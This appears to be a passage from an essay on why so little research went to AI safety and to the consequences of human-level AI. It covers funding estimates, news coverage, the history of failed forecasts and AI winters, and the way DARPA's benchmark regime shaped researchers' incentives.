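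These figures are roughly consistent with Farquhar's total of $1.75 million. MIRI's 2014 tax return, republished by Civic Intelligence, shows revenue of $1,127,845 and an increase in net assets of $180,058, so MIRI spent about $950,000 that year. That leaves about $800,000 of Farquhar's total, which is plausible for the AI-related share of an institute with a budget of about $1 million.

The size of AI research as a whole is much less certain. In January 2014 Jonah Sinick and a co-author at MIRI tried to estimate it, partly to learn whom to persuade. By most of their measures, AI made up about a tenth of computer science. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $169 million in 2011 to the division that funded most of its AI research. Sinick and his co-author assumed that a third of this, $56 million, went to the AI programme, one of three in the division.

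That budget had usually grown by between 4 and 20 per cent a year. Three more years at those rates would bring the AI programme to between $63 million and $97 million in 2014. The ratio for that year is then:

- $1.75 million ÷ $63 million = 2.8 per cent, if the programme grew slowly
- $1.75 million ÷ $97 million = 1.8 per cent, if it grew quickly

Both figures are almost certainly too high as a share of the whole field, because they compare the spending of institutes in two countries with only one programme of one American funder, and leave out military agencies and all private companies. Google, for example, paid more than $400 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status*. That was a purchase price, not a research budget, but it equals about 229 years of the two institutes' combined spending at the 2014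 level.

Counting people gives a smaller fraction. MIRI's three researchers, perhaps ten at Oxford and a few academics working alone come to fewer than twenty, so twenty is a generous round figure. Sinick found about 7,000 members in the IEEE's society for computational intelligence, and 260,000 authors listed under "artificial intelligence" in Microsoft's index of academic papers. Twenty people are 1 in 350 of the first group and 1 in 13,000 of the second. The true fraction is probably between the two, because many AI researchers never joined the society and the index includes people who had published on AI only once.

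### News coverage

Newspaper coverage of the subject also started at a low level, though it grew over time. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000.

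They then paid three online workers to read each paragraph. The workers rated on five-point scales how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked any specific hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or loss of control. Workers agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70 per cent on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

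Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear as present if at least one worker ticked it. They checked this rule against their own reading of paragraphs about military uses of AI, and found that 81 per cent of the ticked paragraphs did express the concern. Requiring two workers to tick it removed the false matches but lost 41 per cent of the real ones. Their counts of specific fears are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

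Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz mention progress in neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel on long-term questions, which Horvitz had helped to lead, but they do not claim to know why coverage rose. Throughout the thirty years there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, and both kinds multiplied after 2009.

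The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, in fewer than 3 of every 100 paragraphs. By the mid-2010s, though, its share of AI articles had more than tripled since the 1980s. The number of AI articles was also rising, so the number that mentioned loss of control grew even faster than its share. The early figures depend on few articles, so "more than tripled" is imprecise. A program trained on the newspaper paragraphs found a similar trend in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

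Fast and Horvitz could search only short summaries of articles published before 1986. From 1956 onwards, just 40 of these summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977, while 247 mentioned robots. Journalists often wrote about "automation" or "electronic brains" instead, so the lack of earlier mentions does not show that the newspaper ignored thinking machines for twenty years. The search would miss much of the 1960s argument about jobs, for example.

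One American newspaper's coverage of AI changed before the research conferences did, though a single newspaper is a poor measure of public opinion. Its articles about AI multiplied after 2009, while the six conferences had 6 matching titles in 2010, 13 in 2011, 6 in 2012, 8 in 2013 and 7 in 2014. The number of matching titles then rose to 24 in 2017.

### Whether privacy, law and machine ethics should count

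A defender of the field could argue that these ratios are unfair because they count only work on superintelligence, and so understate how much work there was on the consequences of AI. Researchers before 2014 did study privacy, legal liability, military robots and machine ethics (how to build machines that follow moral rules).

The title counts allow a rough test, because most of these subjects are on the Brazilian team's list. Suppose that such work received the same share of the field's money and people as its share of matching titles. That share was 0.7 per cent at the conferences in 2013 and 8 per cent in the IEEE journals, though many of the journal matches are probably false. Adding these shares to the earlier ratios gives the following result.

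| | Human-level AI only | Broader topics added at 0.7% | Broader topics added at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, against the NSF's AI programme | 1.8–2.8% | 2.5–3.5% | 9.8–10.8% |
| People, against 7,000 society members | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The share of people is roughly three times as large at the conference rate and nearly thirty times as large at the journal rate. The definition therefore matters a great deal, and it would be wrong to say that the field took no interest in what its products did to people. Even so, more than nine-tenths of the effort went to other work in every case except the most generous estimate for money, which puts the share just under or just over a tenth. That estimate is generous because it accepts a doubtful journal rate and leaves all corporate spending on AI out of the total.

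The objection is a weaker reply to the complaint about human-level AI, because most work on privacy and liability assumes that people remain in charge of the system. Broad counts can also include many papers that have little to do with either question. Juric and colleagues classed 249 papers from one journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*, as technical safety. *AI and Society*, the leading journal for the papers they classed as AI ethics, had 32. Research on how to interpret a program's decisions accounted for most of the field's growth.

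Machine ethics and verification are harder to exclude. Research on how to make a care robot respect a moral rule may also apply to far more capable machines. GiveWell lists verification and security among the topics on which the Future of Life Institute invited proposals in 2015. Farquhar's total is therefore a reasonable estimate of deliberate spending on the problem, but some other researchers were probably helping without meaning to.

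### The share of safety research today

Later counts show growth, mostly under the broader definition. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) continued the Brazilian series and found that the number of papers with ethics-related titles had risen significantly since 2015, although the average number of matches per paper was still low. In 2020 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) began asking authors for a statement on the wider effects of their work.

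The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has made the largest recent counts of AI safety research. It trained a program to recognise such research among hundreds of millions of academic articles, using a deliberately broad definition that includes security and related concerns. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Its later *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, or 2 per cent of all AI research. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent over that later period, but AI research as a whole grew too.

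A similar calculation with the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, puts safety research at about 2.8 per cent of AI articles. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles altogether.

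The rise from 2 to nearly 3 per cent may not be real. In the previous edition, 30 per cent of 45,000 articles, about 13,500, had American authors. The new edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with far more research, yet its American total is lower. At least part of that difference must come from changes in how ETO identifies articles or their authors. A safer conclusion is that safety in the broad sense makes up 2 or 3 per cent of AI research. The comparable figure for conference titles in 2013 was 0.7 per cent. Some of this increase also comes from the method, because a program that uses English titles and abstracts will find relevant papers that a list of 28 title words misses. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI publications was still growing in 2025, so safety research has to keep growing to maintain its share.

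Funding has changed more. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's annual report, puts the 2025 spending of eleven major American safety organisations at $133 million, 76 times Farquhar's estimate for 2014. The report also claims that the leading AI laboratories spend more than this in a day. If so, the safety organisations spent less than 0.3 per cent of what the laboratories spent that year. This comparison presumably leaves out the laboratories' own safety teams, and laboratory spending is not comparable to the NSF programme, so the figures cannot show that safety's share has fallen since 2014. They do suggest that spending on capability has grown so fast that even a 76-fold increase has left safety organisations with a very small share.

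## Failed predictions and the retreat from the general goal

One explanation for such small numbers is that failed predictions made human-level AI a risky subject for researchers. Prominent researchers had forecast it within a few decades, and when it did not appear, funders and other scientists lost patience. Researchers then protected their reputations and grants by working on specific tasks and saying little about the general goal. On this account, discussion of the consequences disappeared too, because researchers who wouldn't talk about building a human-level machine were unlikely to discuss what it might do afterwards.

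### The forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), a former director of MIRI, traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. These are the best known:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted; in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do |
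| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain would probably take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | An explosive development in science, led by machines, would come in about 1978 |
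| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years |

The computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late. In 1959 Good expected to wait about twenty years for his machine, and in 1970 about twenty-four, though the two machines he described were not quite the same. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take between five and five hundred years, a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong. He also said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", the Einsteins first.

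The early programs had encouraged these hopes by doing well on small problems. Many of them worked by search, which means trying sequences of steps until one leads to the answer. If there are ten possible steps at each point, a solution five steps long lies somewhere among 100,000 sequences, and a computer that checks a million a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. A solution twenty steps long lies among 10²⁰ sequences, and checking them all would take about three million years. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) explains that many people had assumed larger problems needed only faster hardware and more memory.

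### Cuts, and the market for expert systems

Funders withdrew from one branch of the field at a time. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing.

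In 1973 the British applied mathematician James Lighthill published a damning review of the whole field of AI. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for many of the field's disappointments, and he judged work on specific practical tasks more favorably than hopes of a general-purpose robot. The British government used his report as the basis for its decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

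The American defence research agency DARPA also became less generous, but failed forecasts were only part of the reason. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 pressed the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) quotes Minsky's recollection that DARPA had earlier "supported people rather than proposals", and that the amendment made it much harder to support visionary researchers. Congress had aimed the amendment at military research in general, so it would have restricted AI funding even if Simon had never made a forecast.

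In his history of the field, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson describes the decade from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" rather than a winter. He accepts that basic research had difficulties, but says that the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. If he is right, people who wanted to work on general intelligence had a much worse decade than the field as a whole, and their colleagues could see that applied work still attracted money.

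Many of the applications were expert systems. R1, a program that configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Two years later, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. AI industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

These programs could use only the knowledge in their rules. MYCIN, a medical program at Stanford, used about 600 rules to diagnose blood infections, and did so better than junior doctors. Ahuja recounts how McCarthy once told it that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test for pregnant women. MYCIN accepted the information because nobody had included a rule that men do not get pregnant.

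Many companies could not keep their promises to customers, and the market collapsed. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, compares the boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, with its many new companies and unrealistic expectations.

Senior researchers had feared an "AI winter" for years. The phrase comes from a 1984 panel discussion, held near the height of the boom. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years, and he wanted them to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". In 1982, Patrick Winston of MIT had told *Fortune* that researchers were "being whipsawed by our history". He said they had exaggerated when money was short, and he feared that another round of romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. These remarks are some of the best evidence that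 the early failures changed how researchers behaved, because even when business was excellent, they were warning each other to be careful about what they said after the claims an older generation had made in the 1960s.

### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but is now commonly exaggerated. In the passage containing his 1960 forecast, for example, Simon also said that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. He evidently expected many people to be working in 1980, and he may not have had a human-level machine in mind.

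The boldest forecast may have been invented. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach's article also claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor, and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

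Some well-placed people were never persuaded. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky added that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the field's methods. AI researchers hardly answered it at the time, though Muehlhauser, who expected to find it poor, later judged it largely correct.

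Claude Shannon, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that people often asked what would happen if machines became cleverer than humans and started to take over. Judging by the machines he knew, he thought this was a long way off and might never happen.

The earliest known survey of expert opinion dates from 1972. The computer scientist Donald Michie reported how long 67 British and American researchers in or near machine intelligence thought it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. Twenty years or less was the answer of 27 per cent, while 32 per cent said between twenty and fifty years and 42 per cent said more than fifty. Only about a quarter were as hopeful as Simon had been in 1960. But they answered after the first disappointments, so the survey can't show what they would have said ten years earlier. Most early papers on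 AI gave no forecast.

This weakens the standard explanation less than it seems to, because a few famous people can embarrass a whole profession. Outsiders remembered Simon's and Minsky's predictions, and younger researchers had to deal with the reputation that resulted.

A more serious difficulty is that the forecasts had not yet failed in the 1950s and 1960s, so researchers had little reason to avoid the general goal. Yet according to Bostrom, the founders gave no serious thought to safety in this period. Minsky was telling people in 1961 that machines might soon surpass them, but his warning about powerful machines with misunderstood goals dates from 1984. Good, who made some of the earliest forecasts, did discuss what would follow, but few of his equally hopeful colleagues joined him. Failed predictions therefore can't explain the neglect before about 1970, although they may help explain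 why it lasted so long afterwards.

The collapse of the expert-systems market doesn't quite fit the story either. The companies that failed had oversold their products, and their failure was weak evidence about whether anyone could build a general machine. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable narrow programs. His evidence includes a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, which contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. That is strikingly few, but the same collection has only five forecasts by the early AI scientists from before 1971, and Muehlhauser warns that its compilers may have missed many others.

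### Other names and separate subjects

The clearest signs of avoidance come from later decades. In 2005 John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that computer scientists had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers" (quoted in Ahuja). Toosi and colleagues trace the habit to the second AI winter, after which researchers preferred titles such as "informatics" and "analytics". Ahuja also lists "knowledge-based systems", "cognitive systems" and "computational intelligence", and notes that such names also helped people get grants.

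The new names show which ambitions researchers thought it safe to admit, though someone who changed the label on a grant application may have kept thinking about the same things. Nilsson complained that concern for respectability had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard them say that, after so much solid progress, the field should not risk its good name.

AI researchers worried about their field's reputation even before the AI winters, and the failed forecasts probably increased that worry. When Nilsson was looking for his first research job in 1961, someone at the Stanford Research Institute warned him that its work on neural networks was "premature" and that joining it might damage his reputation. In 1976 McDermott wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of "crackpottery".

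Meanwhile, according to Ahuja, many researchers had moved by the end of the 1970s into specialities such as speech recognition, computer vision and programs that gave expert advice. These had commercial uses and brought money and academic standing. A 1996 survey by Doyle and a co-author splits AI into ten areas, each with its own problems and methods. One of the ten, cognitive modelling, includes building integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought, which had been the founders' purpose for the whole field.

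By the end of the 1990s most AI researchers had come to define their subject as the study of intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act to maximise their chances of success. Under this definition, a program that solves a single problem counts as a simple agent, and researchers might later combine many such programs into a general one. They could therefore regard narrow work as a contribution to the original goal of human-level AI without having to say how or when anyone would reach it.

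Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, tried to measure how far practice had moved from the popular idea of AI. Most people expect AI to mean machines that behave like humans, but in her surveys of leading textbooks, 987 of 996 references (99 per cent) concerned programs that follow some mathematical ideal of correct behaviour. This is slightly different from measuring the retreat to narrow systems, because a machine could follow a mathematical ideal and still be able to do almost anything.

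### The insiders who objected

Nilsson was the most persistent critic of the retreat. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he described a major shift from programs with general problem-solving abilities to what he called performance programs, which are highly competent within one specialised area. He proposed that a general program should use these specialised programs as tools, much as a person uses a calculator, and he believed that the field was beginning to return to its original goal.

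Ten years later, Nils Nilsson was still arguing for the general goal. His 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" suggested replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "employment test". According to his description, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do to pass, and researchers can measure their progress by the fraction of those jobs that programs have mastered. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

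The test's score is the percentage of listed jobs that programs can do. Researchers could raise it every year by building a separate program for each job, without ever producing a system that could learn a new one. Nilsson's article addressed this weakness by arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He proposed starting with a system that had as few built-in abilities as possible, though he admitted these would still be extensive, and teaching it the rest.

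In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture to Stanford students, Nilsson (2008) showed a sample of the jobs he had in mind, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He then listed about two dozen techniques that AI research had produced and the fields using them, from genomics to business. At the end of the same slide, he remarked that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked "Why?" The transition he had expected in 1995 had evidently not got very far.

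Bostrom names Minsky, McCarthy and Winston as founders who made similar complaints. Douglas Lenat, who had spent decades trying to give a computer common sense, was still making the case in 2016, when he wrote in *WWTS (What Would Turing Say?)* that too many researchers were searching under the lamppost of "shallow processing of big data". He was alluding to the old joke about the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

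These critics were eminent and mostly near the end of their careers, so a forecast could no longer put their jobs at risk. That may be why they were willing to voice their criticism in public. It is also a reason to doubt their account of the motives of younger colleagues, who may simply have disagreed with them about what was worth doing.

### A separate name for the general goal

Some researchers who wanted to work on the original goal decided it needed a new name. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s, after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to him.

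Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), writing from the perspective of AGI research in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, say that the AI movement, after many valiant efforts, "largely settled for research into narrow AI systems". Their article grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, and its twelve authors included Goertzel. They adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work and tried to map a route to it.

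Researchers who tried to set milestones for human-level AI found it hard to choose a starting point, because every research group had its own design and its own assumptions about what should come first. They borrowed from developmental psychology and ordered the milestones along the path from infancy to adulthood. They thought the greatest obstacle, apart from the technical ones, was the lack of a common framework for comparing results between groups. Speech recognition researchers could compare results because they agreed on what counted as a wrongly transcribed word.

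With the new label, people who shared the general goal could at least discuss it among themselves without embarrassment. But the label also associated the goal with a small community that had its own conferences, so a mainstream researcher could decline to discuss human-level AI by saying it was somebody else's field.

### Whether narrowing was simply good science

A defender of the mainstream would say that fear isn't needed to explain any of this, because general methods had failed and specialised ones worked, so sensible people changed what they did. Nilsson provides much of the evidence for this view. He admitted that building general intelligent systems had proved very hard. In *Routes to the Summit*, he compares the field to a mountaineering expedition whose early climbs were easy and later ones hard. The climbers then developed equipment so powerful that many of them left the mountain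 for "green valleys", where they used it on problems in biology, business and defence. He attributes their departure to the appeal of useful work and doesn't mention disgrace.

Researchers had also learned that they were poor judges of which problems were hard. *AI growing up* points out that people assume a machine that plays excellent chess must be superintelligent, but may not be surprised when a machine understands ordinary language, which is far more difficult. It adds that researchers can be just as wrong. Nilsson ended his 2008 lecture with a joking chart that makes the same point. It lists AI as having the skills of a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 and a 20-year-old driver in 2005, with two question marks in place of a date for a 10-year-old child.

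Specialised challenges, by contrast, had clear results. *AI grand challenges AAAI 1996* draws the lesson from Deep Blue that fast, exhaustive search can beat cleverer methods. Many researchers disliked that lesson, but the machine's strength made it hard to dispute. Some people in the field thought the traditional goal was badly chosen as well as distant. Hayes argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that imitating a human in conversation was not a sensible aim and that loyalty to it was now harming the field.

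This explanation is more convincing than fear about what researchers worked on. The search methods of the 1960s broke down on larger problems, and a young scientist who ignored that in 1980 would probably have wasted a career. It is less convincing about what researchers were willing to say. Someone who gives up a method because it doesn't work has no need to hide the name of the field or worry about looking like a dreamer, yet Markoff, Winston and McDermott all describe people who did worry. Both explanations can be true of the same person, who might have moved to speech recognition because it was making progress and kept quiet about thinking machines because of how it would sound.

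Neither explanation accounts for the critics. Nilsson and his allies were not embarrassed by the general goal and talked about it whenever they could. If embarrassment were the main reason researchers didn't discuss the goal's consequences, these critics should have discussed them most, but on the whole they did not. They wanted more work on capability, and they wanted it to be more ambitious. Nilsson used even his employment test, which describes a world where machines can do most paid work, mainly to measure progress towards that world.

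Some exceptions support the original explanation. Omohundro presented his argument about AI drives at an AGI conference, where the audience took general AI seriously. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010), a history of the field that runs to more than 650 pages in its web version, includes a section of about four pages called "Some Possible Consequences of HLAI" (human-level AI), just before the closing summary.

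## How funding and benchmarks rewarded small gains

Researchers who gave up the general goal of human-level AI for specialised problems found those problems easier to fund. From the late 1980s, they increasingly measured their programs on benchmarks. A researcher who raised the best score a little could publish the result, expect colleagues to cite it, and mention it in the next grant application. Studying what human-level AI would do to the world offered no such score to improve. If this is why the question received so little attention, researchers could have neglected it simply by doing the work that earned them money and promotion, without fearing the subject or thinking it silly.

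### From patient money to yearly tests

DARPA funded much of early AI. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The oldest remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without deliverables or even a statement of work. A research group would show a small demonstration program, and colleagues were impressed if no machine had done such a thing before. The field was so small that everyone at a conference knew everyone else, and people relied on these connections to judge whose work was good.

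These are fond memories from people who did well under the system, but they fit Minsky's recollection that the agency supported people rather than proposals. The arrangement's weakness was that a demonstration shows what a program can do once, but gives little idea of how often it fails. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of a 1966 project in which Minsky and Papert, who had strong support from DARPA, asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. After many such promises had failed, DARPA's staff found it hard to tell whether researchers had made any progress.

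John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had doubted Minsky's and McCarthy's hopes in 1961, chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended US government funding for machine translation. In 1969 he wrote an even harsher letter about speech recognition to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of an IBM speech researcher, quotes much of the letter. Pierce compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its promoters of relying on deceit and glamour. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

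Liberman thinks the letter did more damage than the committee's report. Most American companies and universities either stopped working on speech recognition or worked only on very limited versions of it, such as recognizing single words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person. The US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM answered Pierce by comparing programs on the same recordings, using an automatically calculated score. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and adopted this method, with research groups competing against one another. According to Liberman, DARPA mainly wanted to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Some sceptics replied that nobody could turn water into gasoline, whatever they measured. Many researchers also disliked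 the scheme and complained that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

DARPA's terms became stricter after Anthony Tether took over as director in 2001. One interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues that the agency had once paid for crazy ideas that just might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether it wanted to see metrics every year.

The interviewees date the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, more than ten years after Wayne's programme began. Both dates can be right, because DARPA imposed the method on one subject and it took time to spread. In the early 1990s, few papers in computational linguistics had a section evaluating the program they described, but ten years later almost all did.

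### How the Common Task Framework works

Researchers now call this arrangement the Common Task Framework. Each of its four parts removes work that a researcher would otherwise have to do.

| Part | What it consists of | What it saves the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Examples with the right answers, open to every competitor | Collecting and labelling a new set of examples |
| Agreed metric | A formula that turns a program's answers into one number | Arguing about what counts as a good result |
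| Hidden test set | Further examples that competitors cannot see | Having to prove that the program did not simply memorise the answers |
| Referee | A neutral body that runs the test and reports the score | Having to persuade readers to trust the researcher's own account |

In DARPA's competitions the referee was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency.

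The score is usually an average error. In the notation that Freiesleben and Zezulka use, with the sum written out, it is

*R* = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *f* is the program, each *x* is a test example such as a photograph, each *y* is the right answer for that example, and *n* is the number of examples. The function ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so *R* is the fraction of examples the program gets wrong. If the test examples are a random sample and the program has never seen them, *R* is a fair estimate of how often it would get new examples of the same kind wrong.

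Researchers can detect small gains with a large test set. If a program's true error rate is *p*, its measured error rate on *n* test examples will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) by chance. For an error rate of 20 per cent and 100 examples, this is 4 percentage points, so a rival with a measured rate of 18 per cent may not be better. With 10,000 examples it is 0.4 points, and the rival is almost certainly better at that task. A researcher who could never have demonstrated such a small improvement alone can do so at almost no cost, because somebody else has paid for the test.

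The shared data also let researchers check their progress between official tests. People who had objected to two tests a year began running their own every hour. They could change one detail of a program, run it again and keep the change if the score improved. On tasks of this kind, error rates usually fall by a fairly constant percentage each year until they level off. A researcher may celebrate a change of 1 per cent. Many groups found the competitions so useful that they took part without DARPA funding.

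Funders mainly valued proof of gradual progress. Liberman explains that DARPA could use it to justify steady funding for language technology over several decades, even before there was a hugely successful product.

A researcher who wanted to study the consequences of human-level AI had none of these advantages. Nobody had a human-level machine to collect data from, there was no agreed question, and predictions might not be testable for decades. A reviewer reading Omohundro's argument about AI drives in 2008 had to assess the reasoning itself, because there was no benchmark score to compare with earlier work. Researchers who had accepted Pierce's criticism probably saw this as the kind of work he had warned them about.

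Machine learning researchers developed a looser version of the framework. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how a graduate student named David Aha set up an online collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Researchers could download the data, train a program on one part and test it on the rest. They also had the test answers, so the method depended on their promise not to train on the test data.

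*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes a complaint by the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff that many researchers had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Netflix paid a million dollars to the team that best predicted which films its customers would like, but never used the winning program. In both cases people rewarded a better score whether or not anyone needed the program.

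### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. According to Raji and colleagues, at its release it had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier benchmarks. An annual contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017. In the main event, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as particular breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses about each photograph and was counted as wrong only if all five were incorrect.

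| Year | Lowest error rate | Improvement on the previous winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 points, or 9% fewer errors |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 points, or 41% fewer errors |

The 2011 result is a typical publishable step. The winning program still failed on about one photograph in four and worked in broadly the same way as the previous year's winner. Both trained a classifier on measurements of shape and texture that people had designed by hand. But a gain of 2.4 points on such a large test was certainly real, and it was enough to win.

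The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto that learned for itself what to measure in a photograph. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winning rate, so the sudden improvement came from one group. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how the field changed direction, calls AlexNet the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning.

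The rules of the contest were the same in all three years, so benchmarks can reward a radical change as well as a small one. They may even be the best way to make the case for a radical change. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. But some of the language researchers interviewed in 2023 thought the emphasis on metrics had held neural networks back until about 2011, because funders would not support ideas that didn't score well immediately. Neural networks needed years of funded work to beat the established methods, and most people would not take them seriously until they did.

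A study of consequences could not have won over its critics in this way, since there was no contest it could enter.

### What researchers did under these rewards

One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that the immediate goal of a typical paper had to be "another 2%" and the boldface entry in the results table. Interviewees thought a better benchmark score was the only result that reviewers accepted without further justification. Another researcher said that anyone who tried to break with the accepted approach would get bad reviews, which was "fatal these days". A third, asked to pick out their own papers that had merely applied a popular new method to another task, joked that the interviewers could just sort the papers by number of citations.

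The same people did not much admire this kind of work, which they described as easy, obvious, and fit for graduate students. One mid-career researcher was happy to let students improve benchmark scores and wanted to do something more interesting. The pressure therefore seems to have been strongest on people who did not yet have a secure job.

The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, and almost all the participants worked at Western institutions. All had published at least three papers in the field, so the sample excludes anyone who gave up before then. The interviews are good evidence of how successful language researchers see their incentives, but the study was not designed to explain why they had neglected human-level AI.

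Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace how benchmarks had narrowed AI research. An "epistemic monoculture" is, roughly, a field where almost everyone judges knowledge by the same standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarks, summarises part of their case: several established methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after the deep learning boom began in about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame the benchmarks, which favoured deep learning because researchers could reliably improve its scores with more data and computing power. They conclude that when only record accuracy leads to a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

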